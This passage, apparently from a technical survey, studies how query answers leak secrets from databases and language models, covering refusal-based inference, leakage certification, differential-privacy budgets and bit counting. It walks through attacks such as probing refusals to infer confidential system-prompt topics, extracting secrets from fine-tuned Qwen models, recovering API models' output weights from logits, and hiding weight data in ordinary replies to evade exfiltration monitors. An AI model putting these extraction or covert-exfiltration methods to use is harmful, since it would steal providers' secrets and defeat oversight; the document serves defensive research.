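Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, identified a further problem for online auditors, which is that a user can learn from a refusal. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a user asks for the sum of three numbers and receives 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. The largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would not determine any of the three numbers, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The user can therefore work out from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

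Shmatikov's other example involves approximate disclosure. Three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses to give any answer that would narrow one of them to a range of width 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two. The user infers that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100, since any other sum would have left each number a wider range. The auditor then reports that the second and third add up to 50. This rules out the higher range, so the first two numbers are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

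Running an offline audit method before each answer is therefore not enough. A simulatable auditor avoids the problem by using only the past queries, the past answers and the new query, all of which the user already has. The user could predict its decision by running the same calculation, so they learn nothing from a refusal. The auditor checks every database that fits the past answers and refuses if the new answer would disclose a record in any of them. After giving the sum of 15, it would always refuse to give the maximum, because the three values could all be 5. Audit Expert is simulatable because its decisions depend only on which records each query covers, not on the answers.

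The auditor therefore refuses many answers that would have done no harm. Of all the sets of three numbers that add up to 15, only one makes the maximum dangerous to reveal, yet the auditor never reveals it for any of them. The problem is much worse with bits, because any total might equal the number of bits it covers, which would reveal that they are all 1. Shmatikov notes that a test covering all possible databases therefore finds every such query unsafe. An auditor could use the actual values instead, but its refusals can then leak them.

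Kenthapadi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the definition of a breach. Under their probabilistic definition, an answer is harmful if it greatly changes the odds that a secret lies in some small interval. The auditor can draw random databases that fit the past answers, calculate the answer each would give, and refuse only if too many of those answers would shift the odds too far. The auditor still uses only information the user has, but it needs an assumption about how likely different databases were before any queries were answered. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead has the auditor work out everything that each refusal reveals and use it, along with the answers, in later audits. This requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

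The same leak could occur with a closed model. Suppose a provider lets researchers read a model's features but refuses whenever an active feature relates to a confidential instruction in the system prompt. A researcher could try one topic after another and treat each refusal as confirmation that a confidential instruction relates to that topic.

### Questions no algorithm can settle

Some papers prove that checking for disclosure is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always finish with the right answer. These proofs concern questions about all possible databases, of any size.

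One such question is query determinacy, which is whether the answers to a set of permitted queries fix the answer to a secret query in every database. This can be hard to tell even in small cases. Suppose users of a database of one-way flights can see which pairs of airports are linked by exactly three flights in a row, and which by exactly four. The two lists reveal all the pairs linked by exactly five, even though no combination of threes and fours adds up to five. Airport x reaches y in five flights exactly when there is an airport z such that x reaches z in four, and every airport that reaches z in three also reaches y in four. If there is such a z, the first stop on a four-flight route from x to z is three flights from z, so it is four flights from y, and x is therefore five flights from y. Conversely, if there is a five-flight route from x to y, its last stop before y can serve as z.

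A conjunctive query joins several conditions with "and". Tomasz Gogacz and Jerzy Marcinkowski proved in *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015) that determinacy is undecidable for conjunctive queries when databases may be infinite. In *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm* (2016), they proved the same for finite databases. A computer can search for a counterexample to determinacy, which is a pair of finite databases that agree on the permitted answers but differ on the secret one. The search eventually finds such a pair if one exists, but otherwise it never ends, and the 2016 theorem rules out any general method for deciding when to stop. In *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy* (2018), Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja showed that the problem stays undecidable even when each query asks only for pairs connected by one of a finite list of paths.

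For conjunctive queries, determinacy becomes decidable when the auditor has a particular log, because the actual answers are then part of the problem. If two databases give the logged answers but differ on the secret answer, the auditor can reduce both to the entries that produce the logged answers and the difference. The auditor therefore only needs to search databases up to a certain size.

*An Equational Logic Based Approach to the Security Problem against Inference Attacks* (Ishihara, Morita and colleagues, 2006) studies databases that link objects through functions. In its example, one function gives the computer an employee uses, and another gives the room where a computer stands. An employee's office is defined as the location of their computer. A user may look up an employee's computer and office, but the locations of computers are secret. If John uses a computer called mars and his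 office is A626, the user can infer that mars is in A626. If the user may instead look up offices and the locations of computers, they cannot infer which computer John uses. They learn that John's office is A626 and that mars is there, but John might use a different computer in the same room.

A model is likewise a chain of functions. A researcher who sees a layer's input activations and its output learns what the layer does to those activations. Knowing what the layer does and seeing its output may not reveal the input activations, since several inputs can give the same output.

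Ishihara and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether any database of a given design would let a user infer the result of a forbidden query. They also gave a test that always finishes. It overestimates what users can infer, so it never approves an unsafe query but may reject safe ones. The test is exact when no function definition in the design uses the same variable twice and the queries meet the same restriction.

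Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti studied a more active method, controlled query evaluation. The database keeps a record of what the user knows, and a program called a censor checks whether a new answer, combined with that record, would logically imply a secret. If it would, the censor refuses or gives a false answer. For refusals to be uninformative, the censor must also refuse when the opposite answer would have implied a secret, as a simulatable auditor does. No algorithm can decide whether one set of statements implies another in full first-order logic, so Biskup and Bonatti restricted the query language to make the censor's check decidable.

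It is still decidable whether a log of queries discloses the weights of one particular model, because the model has a fixed number of weights and a computer stores each in a fixed number of bits. An auditor could in principle run every possible set of weights on the logged queries and keep the sets that give the logged answers. For a toy model with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, however, the number of sets to try has 4,817 digits. Auditors would need a much faster method, and the result for bits suggests that one may not exist for every kind of query.

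### Certifying that no prompt leaks

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) apply complexity theory directly to language models. They assume a complete description of the model, a limit on prompt length, and a test that decides whether an output counts as a leak. They ask how hard it is to find a leaking prompt and how hard it is to certify that there is none.

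A single leaking prompt is easy to check by running it and applying the test. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. If the model always gives the same output to the same prompt, certifying that every prompt is safe is coNP-complete. A model that chooses tokens at random may leak on only some runs, so a provider might accept a small probability of leakage. Certifying that no prompt exceeds that probability also requires counting the random choices that lead to a leak, which puts the problem in coNP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than coNP. If the only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities that the model has computed, the counting is easy and the problem is in coNP again.

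Designing a defence is harder still. The problem is to decide whether some modification of the model keeps a list of ordinary outputs unchanged and makes every prompt safe. Feng and Stiller prove that this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP.

These results allow the model to be any efficient computation, so a particular architecture might be easier. Feng and Stiller found one kind of attention model that an auditor can certify quickly. Suppose a single attention head decides between a safe token and a leaking one. Its output is a weighted average, A/B, where A and B are sums with one term for each token of the prompt and B is positive. The model leaks if

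β + A/B > 0

for some constant β. Multiplying by B gives

βB + A > 0

The left side is now a sum with one term per token, so an auditor can find the worst prompt by choosing the worst token at each position separately. The method still works if earlier layers mix information between tokens, as long as each position depends on only a short stretch of text.

With two heads, the condition becomes β + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂ > 0. Clearing the fractions leaves products of sums, so the best choice at one position depends on the choices at all the others, and exact certification is already coNP-complete. It is also coNP-complete with two layers that each have a single head spanning the whole prompt, and production models have many heads in many layers.

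A provider that cannot certify a model might test a sample of prompts. To measure what sampling misses, Feng and Stiller planted made-up 16-character secrets in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the models to refuse requests for the secrets. They wrote 4,096 prompts for each secret by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims and the form of output requested. They ran all the prompts for 48 pairs of a secret and a trained version of a model. In 30 of the pairs, the model leaked the secret on at least one prompt.

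Testing 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak for an expected 41% of those 30 pairs. Most of the misses come from 13 pairs with at most seven leaking prompts each. When only one prompt leaks, a random sample of 256 has about a 6% chance of including it, and an auditor would need to test 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance. A method that favoured prompts resembling earlier leaks found about 28% of the leaking prompts instead of 6%, but it missed every leak in about as many pairs because it needed a first leak to compare prompts with. If an auditor tests 256 random prompts and none leaks, up to 46 of the 4,096 could still leak at the 95% confidence level.

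Even the complete check covered only the prompts and running conditions that Feng and Stiller used. One pair leaked when the computer processed prompts in batches of eight but not one at a time. A separate search with other prompts also recovered that secret.

Feng and Stiller study single prompts and text outputs, not sequences of interpretability queries. Their experiment counts a leak only when one output contains the whole secret, so it would not count a user obtaining one character from each of 16 answers. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes this kind of attack on a system in which an AI auditor inspects private data and gives only a few permitted replies. By asking questions such as whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, a dishonest user can learn L bits in L queries. The system therefore limits the total number of queries.

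The hardness results also apply to longer exchanges, because one text query is a special case of a sequence. Certifying every possible sequence of interpretability queries would therefore be at least as hard in the worst case. The fast method for a single attention head doesn't apply to sequences, since it checks one output at a time.

### A ledger for linear layers

Checking a log is a smaller task than certifying every possible query, and for a linear layer the matrix test is nearly ready to use. In a layer y = Wx, each input x serves as a query row. All the rows of W receive the same input, so one ledger can cover the whole layer. The ledger described here is hypothetical.

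Whenever an answer lets a researcher pair an input of the layer with its output, the provider reduces the input against the rows already in the ledger. If nothing is left, the researcher could have calculated the output from earlier answers. Otherwise the remainder becomes a new row. Once the number of rows, which is the rank of the ledger, reaches d, the number of values in each input, the researcher can calculate all of W.

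In the earlier example of recovering a linear layer, the researcher sent (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). After the first two queries, the ledger contains (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1). Its rank is 2 out of 3, and the queries have not disclosed any weight. The third input would add the row (0, 0, 2) and raise the rank to 3, disclosing all the weights, so an online auditor would refuse it. But the auditor could allow (2, 3, 1), which is twice the first ledger row plus three times the second, because the researcher can already work out that the first number in its output is −1.8.

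The ledger also detects the steering attack on the output layer, in which the researcher added 1 to the second number of z, changing it from (2, 1, 3) to (2, 2, 3). The difference is the unit vector (0, 1, 0), so the ledger shows that the second weight for every token has leaked, although the ledger's rank is only 2. A provider would therefore watch for unit vectors as well as limit the rank. The rank also gives a warning that checking individual weights does not, because it rises steadily while every weight is still undetermined. It also counts each token separately, so a long prompt is not counted as one small query.

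The check requires modest computing resources. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the ledger stores at most about 17 million numbers, as many as the layer has weights. Checking one input takes at most about 17 million multiplications, roughly as many as the layer uses to process a token.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu's theorem implies that the answers do not constrain W's output on any input outside the span of the recorded inputs. This holds if the weights can be any real numbers, the recorded input-answer pairs are the only information anyone has about them, and one ledger covers everyone who might share answers, but real models and users break each of these conditions.

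Non-linear steps can reveal information about a layer even when the provider never returns that layer's output. For example, an attacker can recover the weights of the two-layer ReLU network from gradients. The provider returns only the network's final output and its gradient, so the first layer's ledger stays empty while the attacker recovers that layer. The provider could instead add a row to the ledger of every layer that an answer depends on. But each token of ordinary text passes through all the layers, so about 4,096 tokens of varied text could fill every ledger of that width without a single interpretability query. This method would still undercount what gradients reveal, because a linear model's gradient reveals all d weights in one query and the ledger would record only one row.

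Refusals can leak information here too. A researcher who knows the input to the layer can predict whether the ledger will refuse a query. But deep inside a model, the input depends on the secret weights of earlier layers, so the researcher may not know it. A refusal then reveals that the hidden input lies outside the recorded span.

Prior knowledge can let a researcher recover weights from queries with a small span. Suppose the closed model started from an open one, and the researcher knows that the third weight in the first row of the example is still 0.8. The first two answers then give the other two weights in that row, −1.2 and 0.5, although the rank is only 2. A provider that knew about this overlap could add the known weight to a separate ledger for that row. Other kinds of knowledge cannot be recorded in a ledger. In some heavily compressed models, every weight is −1, 0 or 1. If a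 researcher sends such a layer the input (1, 3, 9) and one output is −2, the weights for that output must be 1, −1 and 0, because no other combination gives −2. This one answer discloses three weights, but the ledger records a rank of only 1. To catch this, the provider would have to solve the harder kind of audit that Kleinberg and colleagues studied for bits.

A thief may not need to reach full rank either. If a layer's inputs on ordinary text lie mostly in 500 of its 4,096 dimensions, a thief whose queries cover those 500 can imitate the layer well enough for ordinary use.

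Users can easily defeat separate ledgers by colluding. If one user sends (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and another sends (1, 0, 1), neither ledger shows a disclosed weight, but together the users have the whole matrix. A single shared ledger would detect this, but every user would draw on the same allowance, and one user could deliberately exhaust it. A layer with 4,096 inputs can give at most 4,096 independent answers before it is fully known. If 100 research groups shared these equally, each would get about 40 tokens' worth of activations, or a couple of sentences.

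## Leakage budgets and how they add up

A ledger of exact answers shows whether the answers so far determine a secret. Differential privacy instead measures leakage on a continuous scale. The data holder adds random noise to every answer, uses the amount of noise to calculate the most that the answer could reveal, and subtracts that amount from a leakage budget. When the budget runs out, the data holder stops answering.

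The definition compares two neighbouring databases, which are identical except for one person's entry. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard form. A method M of answering queries is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases x and x′ and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) in S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's entry can change the probability of any answer, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If δ is 0, one person's entry can multiply the probability of an answer by at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so the entry can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

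Suppose a database counts people with a disease. Changing one entry changes the count by at most 1, so the data holder can reach ε = 0.1 by adding Laplace noise with a scale of 10. The reply is then off by 10 on average, which is a large error in a count of 50 people but a negligible one in a count of a million. If a user knows every other record and thinks the last person has a 50% chance of having the disease, the reply can make the user at most 52.5% sure either way.

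### A hundred answers

Under the basic composition theorem, the ε values of the individual answers add up. If a database gives 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is 10. The same user could then move from even odds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, so a total of 10 gives hardly any protection.

That total assumes that all 100 answers leak as much as they can in the same direction. The noise makes this very unlikely, because some replies will happen to point towards the truth and others away from it. The advanced composition theorem uses this to prove a lower total for k answers, in exchange for a small δ:

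total ε = ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 4.80, for a total of about 5.9. The odds can now reach about 350 to 1, with a 1 in 100,000 probability that this bound fails. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with a smaller first term, which lowers the total to 5.3.

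The square root helps most when there are many answers. With these values of ε and δ, basic composition gives the lower total for up to 28 answers, and advanced composition does after that. A database could give 10,000 answers for a total of about 5.8 by reducing ε to 0.01 for each, so 100 times as many answers need only ten times as much noise. A stricter budget makes each answer less accurate. To keep the total for 100 answers to 1, the data holder would need an ε of 0.02 per answer, and a typical count would be wrong by 50.

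### Queries chosen along the way

These theorems let a user choose each query after seeing earlier answers, but they assume that the number of answers and the ε of each are fixed in advance. Researchers rarely know either that early, because a surprising result may call for 50 more runs or one very precise measurement.

Rogers and colleagues show that putting the values a user actually chose into the advanced composition formula doesn't always give a valid total. The advanced theorem relies on revealing and misleading replies partly cancelling, but a user who keeps asking until a reply passes some threshold can stop when they have not cancelled. Adding up the chosen values, as in basic composition, still gives a valid total.

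Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this setting. A privacy filter has a fixed budget and outputs either "continue" or "halt" after each round, so that the whole interaction stays within the budget. A privacy odometer works without a fixed budget and gives a running upper limit on the leakage so far, which with high probability is correct in every round. They proved that a filter can match advanced composition up to constant factors, but an odometer's limit sometimes has to be slightly higher.

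Whitehouse and colleagues later removed the constant factors for filters. Their filter adds up the squares of the ε values. For δ = 0.00001 and a total ε of 5.3, the squares can add up to at most 1. This allows a researcher 25 answers at ε = 0.2, 100 at 0.1, or 400 at 0.05. The researcher could also ask 50 questions at 0.1, look at the results, and then ask 200 more at 0.05.

Unlike the ledger for linear layers, a filter's decision depends only on the ε values, which the user already knows, so a refusal reveals nothing. A filter also works for secrets that the ledger's equations cannot describe. As with the ledger, collusion is a problem unless all users share one filter and its budget.

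### Training records

Differential privacy protects training records in much the same way as it protects records in a database. The training set is the database, and the trained weights are the answer to a query. During training, the company limits how much any record can affect each update to the weights and adds noise to the updates.

According to the post-processing theorem, anything calculated from a differentially private output has the same guarantee, as long as the calculation does not use the private data again. The provider calculates activations, gradients and the effects of interventions from differentially private weights and an input that the researcher supplies, so it can answer any number of interpretability queries, or even publish the weights, without using more of the training records' privacy budget.

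Some interpretability tools use the training data again. To explain a feature, researchers often look at the training texts that activate it most strongly, and a provider that showed them those texts would be releasing private records directly. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same records would also have to be counted against the leakage budget. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a person with 50 records in the training set could face up to 50 times ε in leakage. The guarantee also doesn't hide how a company selects its data, because two selection methods produce training sets that differ in far more than one record.

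A provider can't easily add this protection to a finished model. The provider would have to scale the noise in its answers to the largest change one training record could cause in an activation. That change is hard to limit, since changing one record could alter every weight during training.

### Weights and other secrets

For weights, it is hard to decide which models count as neighbours. The provider could define neighbours as models that differ in a single weight. Noise would then hide each weight, but the answers could still describe the model's overall behaviour accurately, and a thief who wants a working copy doesn't need any particular weight to be right.

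The provider could instead treat any two models of the same design as neighbours. Answers from a trained model would then have to look almost the same as answers from one with random weights, so a researcher would learn nothing. Between these extremes, the provider could choose a distance and hide all differences smaller than that. To choose it, the provider would have to know how close a copy must be to the original before it becomes valuable, which depends on what the thief wants to do with the copy.

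A system prompt raises the same problem, because a company writes one to change the model's behaviour. If all possible system prompts were neighbours, the prompt could have almost no effect on the answers.

*AUTOLYCUS* (2023) tested whether protecting the training data also protects the model. Its attack copies small models using the explanations that accompany their predictions. Adding noise to the training data, with ε between 1 and 1.1, didn't stop the copying and hardly moved the models' decision boundaries. Adding enough noise to one type of explanation did stop it, but this reduced the explanations' usefulness more than it reduced the attack's success.

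### Noise that protects a function

Some researchers have designed noise to hide the model itself. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, considered classifiers that return only a label. An attacker learns most about such a model from two similar inputs that get different labels, since the decision boundary must run between them. The defence therefore marks out a zone around the boundary and gives random wrong labels there. For a model with two labels, it returns the true label with probability

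1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

In this definition, ε limits how well someone can tell from two noisy labels in the zone whether the true labels are the same. According to *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), the tests used ε = 0.01. At that value, the formula implies that about 46% of the noisy labels in the zone are wrong.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues state that an attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they send, but their definition compares only two replies at a time. Suppose an attacker sends 800 slightly different inputs from the same side of the boundary. About 54% of the replies will carry the true label, and a simple majority will be right about 98% of the time. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. The inputs must differ because the defence stores its reply to each one,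 so repeating an input doesn't work. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) points out that the defence's designers did not discuss how to set the privacy budget, and that extraction came close to 90% in their own tests when the attacker sent many queries. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) cites a later, simpler attack that the defence cannot stop unless it stores replies.

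Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) proposed a more general framework called "Model Privacy", which measures a defence by its privacy level and its utility loss. The privacy level is the error in the attacker's copy after n queries, assuming the best attack from a given set and the model that is hardest for that attack to copy. The utility loss is the average squared error in the answers that honest users receive. One defence is better than another if it has a higher privacy level for the same utility loss.

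Researchers found that adding independent noise to each answer gives weak protection. An attacker copying a linear function needs more queries than without noise, but can average the noise away. The squared error in the copy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries.

Correlated noise is harder to remove than independent noise, because neighbouring answers share much of the same error. If noise of variance 1 is added to a fairly smooth function with one input, an attacker's squared error after a million queries would be around 0.0001 with independent noise and around 0.06 with strongly correlated noise, ignoring constant factors. The simplest correlated noise is a fixed offset added to every answer. An attacker who predicts each output from the nearest recorded answers then copies the offset along with the model. Wang and colleagues prove that no other defence beats a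 fixed offset against this attacker by more than a constant factor.

A fixed offset would not protect a model from interpretability queries. When a researcher subtracts an unsteered run from a steered one, the offset cancels, and the difference reveals the output weight just as it would without the offset. The proofs assume that attackers and honest users draw their inputs independently from the same distribution and that each answer is a single number. Neither assumption holds for someone who patches activations and reads back whole vectors.

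Wang and colleagues' most effective defence depends on knowing the attacker's method. If the attacker fits a polynomial and chooses its degree automatically, the defender can calculate errors from the queries that lead the attacker to choose far too high a degree. The copy's error can then be many times larger than the error honest users see. An attacker who already knows the right degree would not fall for this.

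Other defences keep a running total without proving a limit on leakage. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) estimates the differential-privacy loss from each user's queries and makes users with higher losses solve longer computational puzzles before they get an answer. This slows extraction, but the defence never refuses a query. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of each class's important region a series of queries has covered. Once the total for a class passes a threshold, the defence returns probabilities designed to worsen any copy trained on them. A researcher who received these answers would draw false conclusions about the model.

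### Counting bits

A provider that counts bits doesn't have to choose neighbours. An answer with four possible values carries at most two bits, so 100 such answers carry at most 200 bits. This limit holds for every kind of secret, and the provider doesn't need to know how the attacker works.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this idea to estimate how many queries an attack needs. Suppose a secret has K equally likely values and each answer leaks at most I bits about it. An attacker who wants to fail with probability at most p needs at least

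((1 − p) log₂K − 1) / I

queries. For a 256-bit key, one-bit answers and a 1% chance of failure, this gives 253 queries. Asking for the key one bit at a time takes 256, so the limit is nearly exact.

The formula log₂(1/p)/I, where p is the failure rate and I is the number of bits leaked per query, leaves out the size of the secret, so it is not a lower limit in general on the number of queries needed to learn the secret. If the secret is a single yes or no and one answer reveals it, one query is enough, but the formula gives about ten for a failure rate of one in a thousand. A provider that relied on it could overestimate how many queries are safe.

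Kaneko and Baldwin also attacked seven language models, trying to recover a hidden system prompt, get harmful output, or restore text they had made the model forget. An attack needed about 1,000 queries with only the answer text, about 100 with logits, and a few dozen with the model's visible reasoning. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the estimated leakage per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. Fixed lists of prompts needed far more queries and didn't follow this pattern.

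Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments support hiding logits and reasoning from untrusted users, but their leakage estimates are not safe to count against a budget. The estimates are lower limits, so the true leakage could be higher. A provider needs an upper limit, which it can calculate directly from the number of possible answers.

*Agentic Witnessing*, the system in which an AI auditor inspects private data, sets its leakage budget by limiting the number of questions and the possible replies. The auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each reply leaks at most two bits. A typical session of 40 questions can therefore leak at most 80 bits, which is too few to disclose a full 256-bit key but enough to disclose a six-digit code of about 20 bits.

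However, the limit applies to each session separately. Four sessions could leak 320 bits, enough for the whole key, so a provider would need to keep a running total across sessions and across users who might cooperate. The time an auditor takes to reply could also leak information. The paper suggests making every reply take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but the prototype did not do this, and it only simulated the secure hardware that would keep the data private.

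Forty questions can still support a useful audit. In one test the system audited its own code, and resolving a complex question, such as whether the code did what the paper described, took five to ten questions to the auditor. During an early audit, it correctly reported that the code did not yet include the query budget described in the draft paper. A provider could let such an auditor run interpretability queries internally and release only its verdicts. Outside researchers would then have to trust the auditor's judgement, since they could not look at the activations themselves.

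### How many answers are as large as the model

Bit counting also limits what the answers can reveal about the weights. If all the answers together contain fewer bits than the weights, they cannot determine every possible set of weights. The following figures are arithmetic for a hypothetical model, not a limit that any company has published.

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. Suppose it has 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, so that each vector takes up about 16 KB. The table shows how many answers of each kind it takes to reach 140 GB.

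| Answer | Size | Number that equals 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1.12 trillion |
| One number, such as the effect of a patch | 2 bytes | 70 billion |
| One activation vector | 16 KB | 8.5 million |
| All vectors for a 1,000-token prompt at 80 layers | 1.3 GB | 107 |

A researcher who reads activations at every layer collects as much data as the model's own size after about 107 prompts. A researcher who receives a single number per query, at one query per second, would need more than 2,200 years to collect the same amount. The Space Needle experiment, with its 400 patched runs, returns 800 bytes. A provider that capped the data returned at 1% of the model's size could allow 700 million patching results but only one fully recorded prompt.

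Most of the information in an activation is about the input text, so 107 prompts may not be enough to steal the model. For a single linear layer, though, the limit is exact, because the layer can be recovered from as many numbers as it has weights. A square layer of width 8,192 has about 67 million weights, and 8,192 outputs, each containing 8,192 numbers, are enough to solve for them.

Even a cap well below 140 GB may not prevent theft if the closed model started from a published one, because the thief then needs only the difference between them. Companies often adapt a model by adding the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix. For a square weight matrix of width 8,192 and a product of rank 16, the two thin matrices contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. If the same ratio held throughout the model, the difference would take up about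 550 MB, less than half of what one fully recorded prompt returns.

Weights also contain a lot of detail that a working copy can do without. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss, if they were willing to train the model further afterwards to repair it. That would reduce the 140 GB to between 8.8 and 1.4 GB, and the 107 prompts to between seven and one. The paper assumes a thief who already has the weights and compresses them before sending them out. A researcher who sees only activations can't choose such a compact form, so the result lowers the amount of information a copy needs but doesn't show how to obtain it through queries.

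A thief may also want only part of the model. One steering vector takes up 16 KB, and a company may have spent months finding the right one. A 16-character password is about a thousand times smaller than a single activation vector. Distillation can work even if the answers to the queries don't determine the weights, so a cap based on the size of the weights doesn't guarantee protection against it.

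### Limits on outgoing data

AI companies already use the size of the weights to defend against a different threat, an intruder who has broken into the servers and tries to send the weights out. Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, its security standard for more capable models, lists controls on outgoing bandwidth among its protections. The company's announcement, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, says such controls "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough that an intruder would have great difficulty sending out the weights before anyone noticed.

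A leakage budget has to limit the total amount leaked, because a slow leak can continue indefinitely under a limit on the rate of traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, argue that a slow enough leak of weights may not matter, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. To detect intruders who hide data in ordinary replies, they recompute what the model should have written and look for differences. In one open model, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. They estimate that the defence would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

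This delay does not protect small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a provider can run after every reply, indefinitely, while keeping the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level. Over 250 replies, the test failed to detect some attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, or roughly ten pages of text.

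Neither defence works well for interpretability queries. Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases in which a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, and an activation that a researcher requested is intended output, so the check would not flag it, whatever it revealed. Bandwidth limits are hard to apply because activations are much larger than text. A thousand tokens of text take up about 4 KB, while their activations at 80 layers take up 1.3 GB, over 300,000 times as much. A provider that raised its limit to let researchers download activations would also let an intruder take out more data. It could keep the limit low by running the analysis on its own servers and sending out only the results, such as the 800 bytes from a patching experiment.

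## Extraction experiments at each level of access

Counting bits gives an upper bound on how much a set of answers could reveal, but it does not show whether anyone can recover the weights from them. Researchers have tested this by attacking models for which they or the model's owner could check the results against the true weights. In general, more detailed answers have let them extract larger targets.

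### Labels

The least informative answer in these experiments is a single label, which carries at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits when there are ten possible labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted small image classifiers from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The classifiers had four or six hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and were trained on pictures of handwritten digits or clothing.

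The attack looks for bends in the boundary between two labels, which occur where a hidden unit switches on or off. It recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switch. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the model runs in high-precision arithmetic.

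Attacks of this kind first recover a unit's weights up to sign. Earlier methods needed many more queries to determine the signs, but Ito and colleagues did so from data they had already collected. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, they got 506 of 510 signs right, although the largest networks they fully extracted had 16 units per layer. Because the improvement came from better analysis of the same answers, a query log that is safe against today's attacks may become unsafe later, when the provider can no longer withhold the answers.

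### Output probabilities

A language model's logits reveal much more than a label, because the list of logits is far longer than the activation z that produces it. Take a toy model with two numbers in z and four tokens, whose output weights are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

| z | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

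The third list of logits is twice the first plus the second. Any further list will also be a combination of the first two, because z has only two numbers. The lists therefore have rank 2, and an attacker who collects enough of them can learn the model's width by counting the independent ones. A provider would track this same rank in a ledger. The independent lists also give the output weights, up to multiplication by an invertible matrix.

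Carlini and colleagues used this structure in 2024 to attack five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its "logit bias" setting let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of logits by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five and correcting for the added bias.

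| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million queries, $1 | under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million queries, $2 | under 40 million queries, $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million queries, $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million queries, $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
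| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million queries, $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not extract the output matrices of the last three models, to protect the weights. After allowing for the invertible matrix, the typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In tests on open models, a random matrix differed from the true weights by about 0.02.

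Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently used the same structure to estimate the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs. Rounding errors make outputs look slightly independent even after the true rank has been reached, so they looked for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components and found it between components 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. They also guessed that the model has around 7 billion active weights, since most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights. The widths that OpenAI confirmed remain unpublished.

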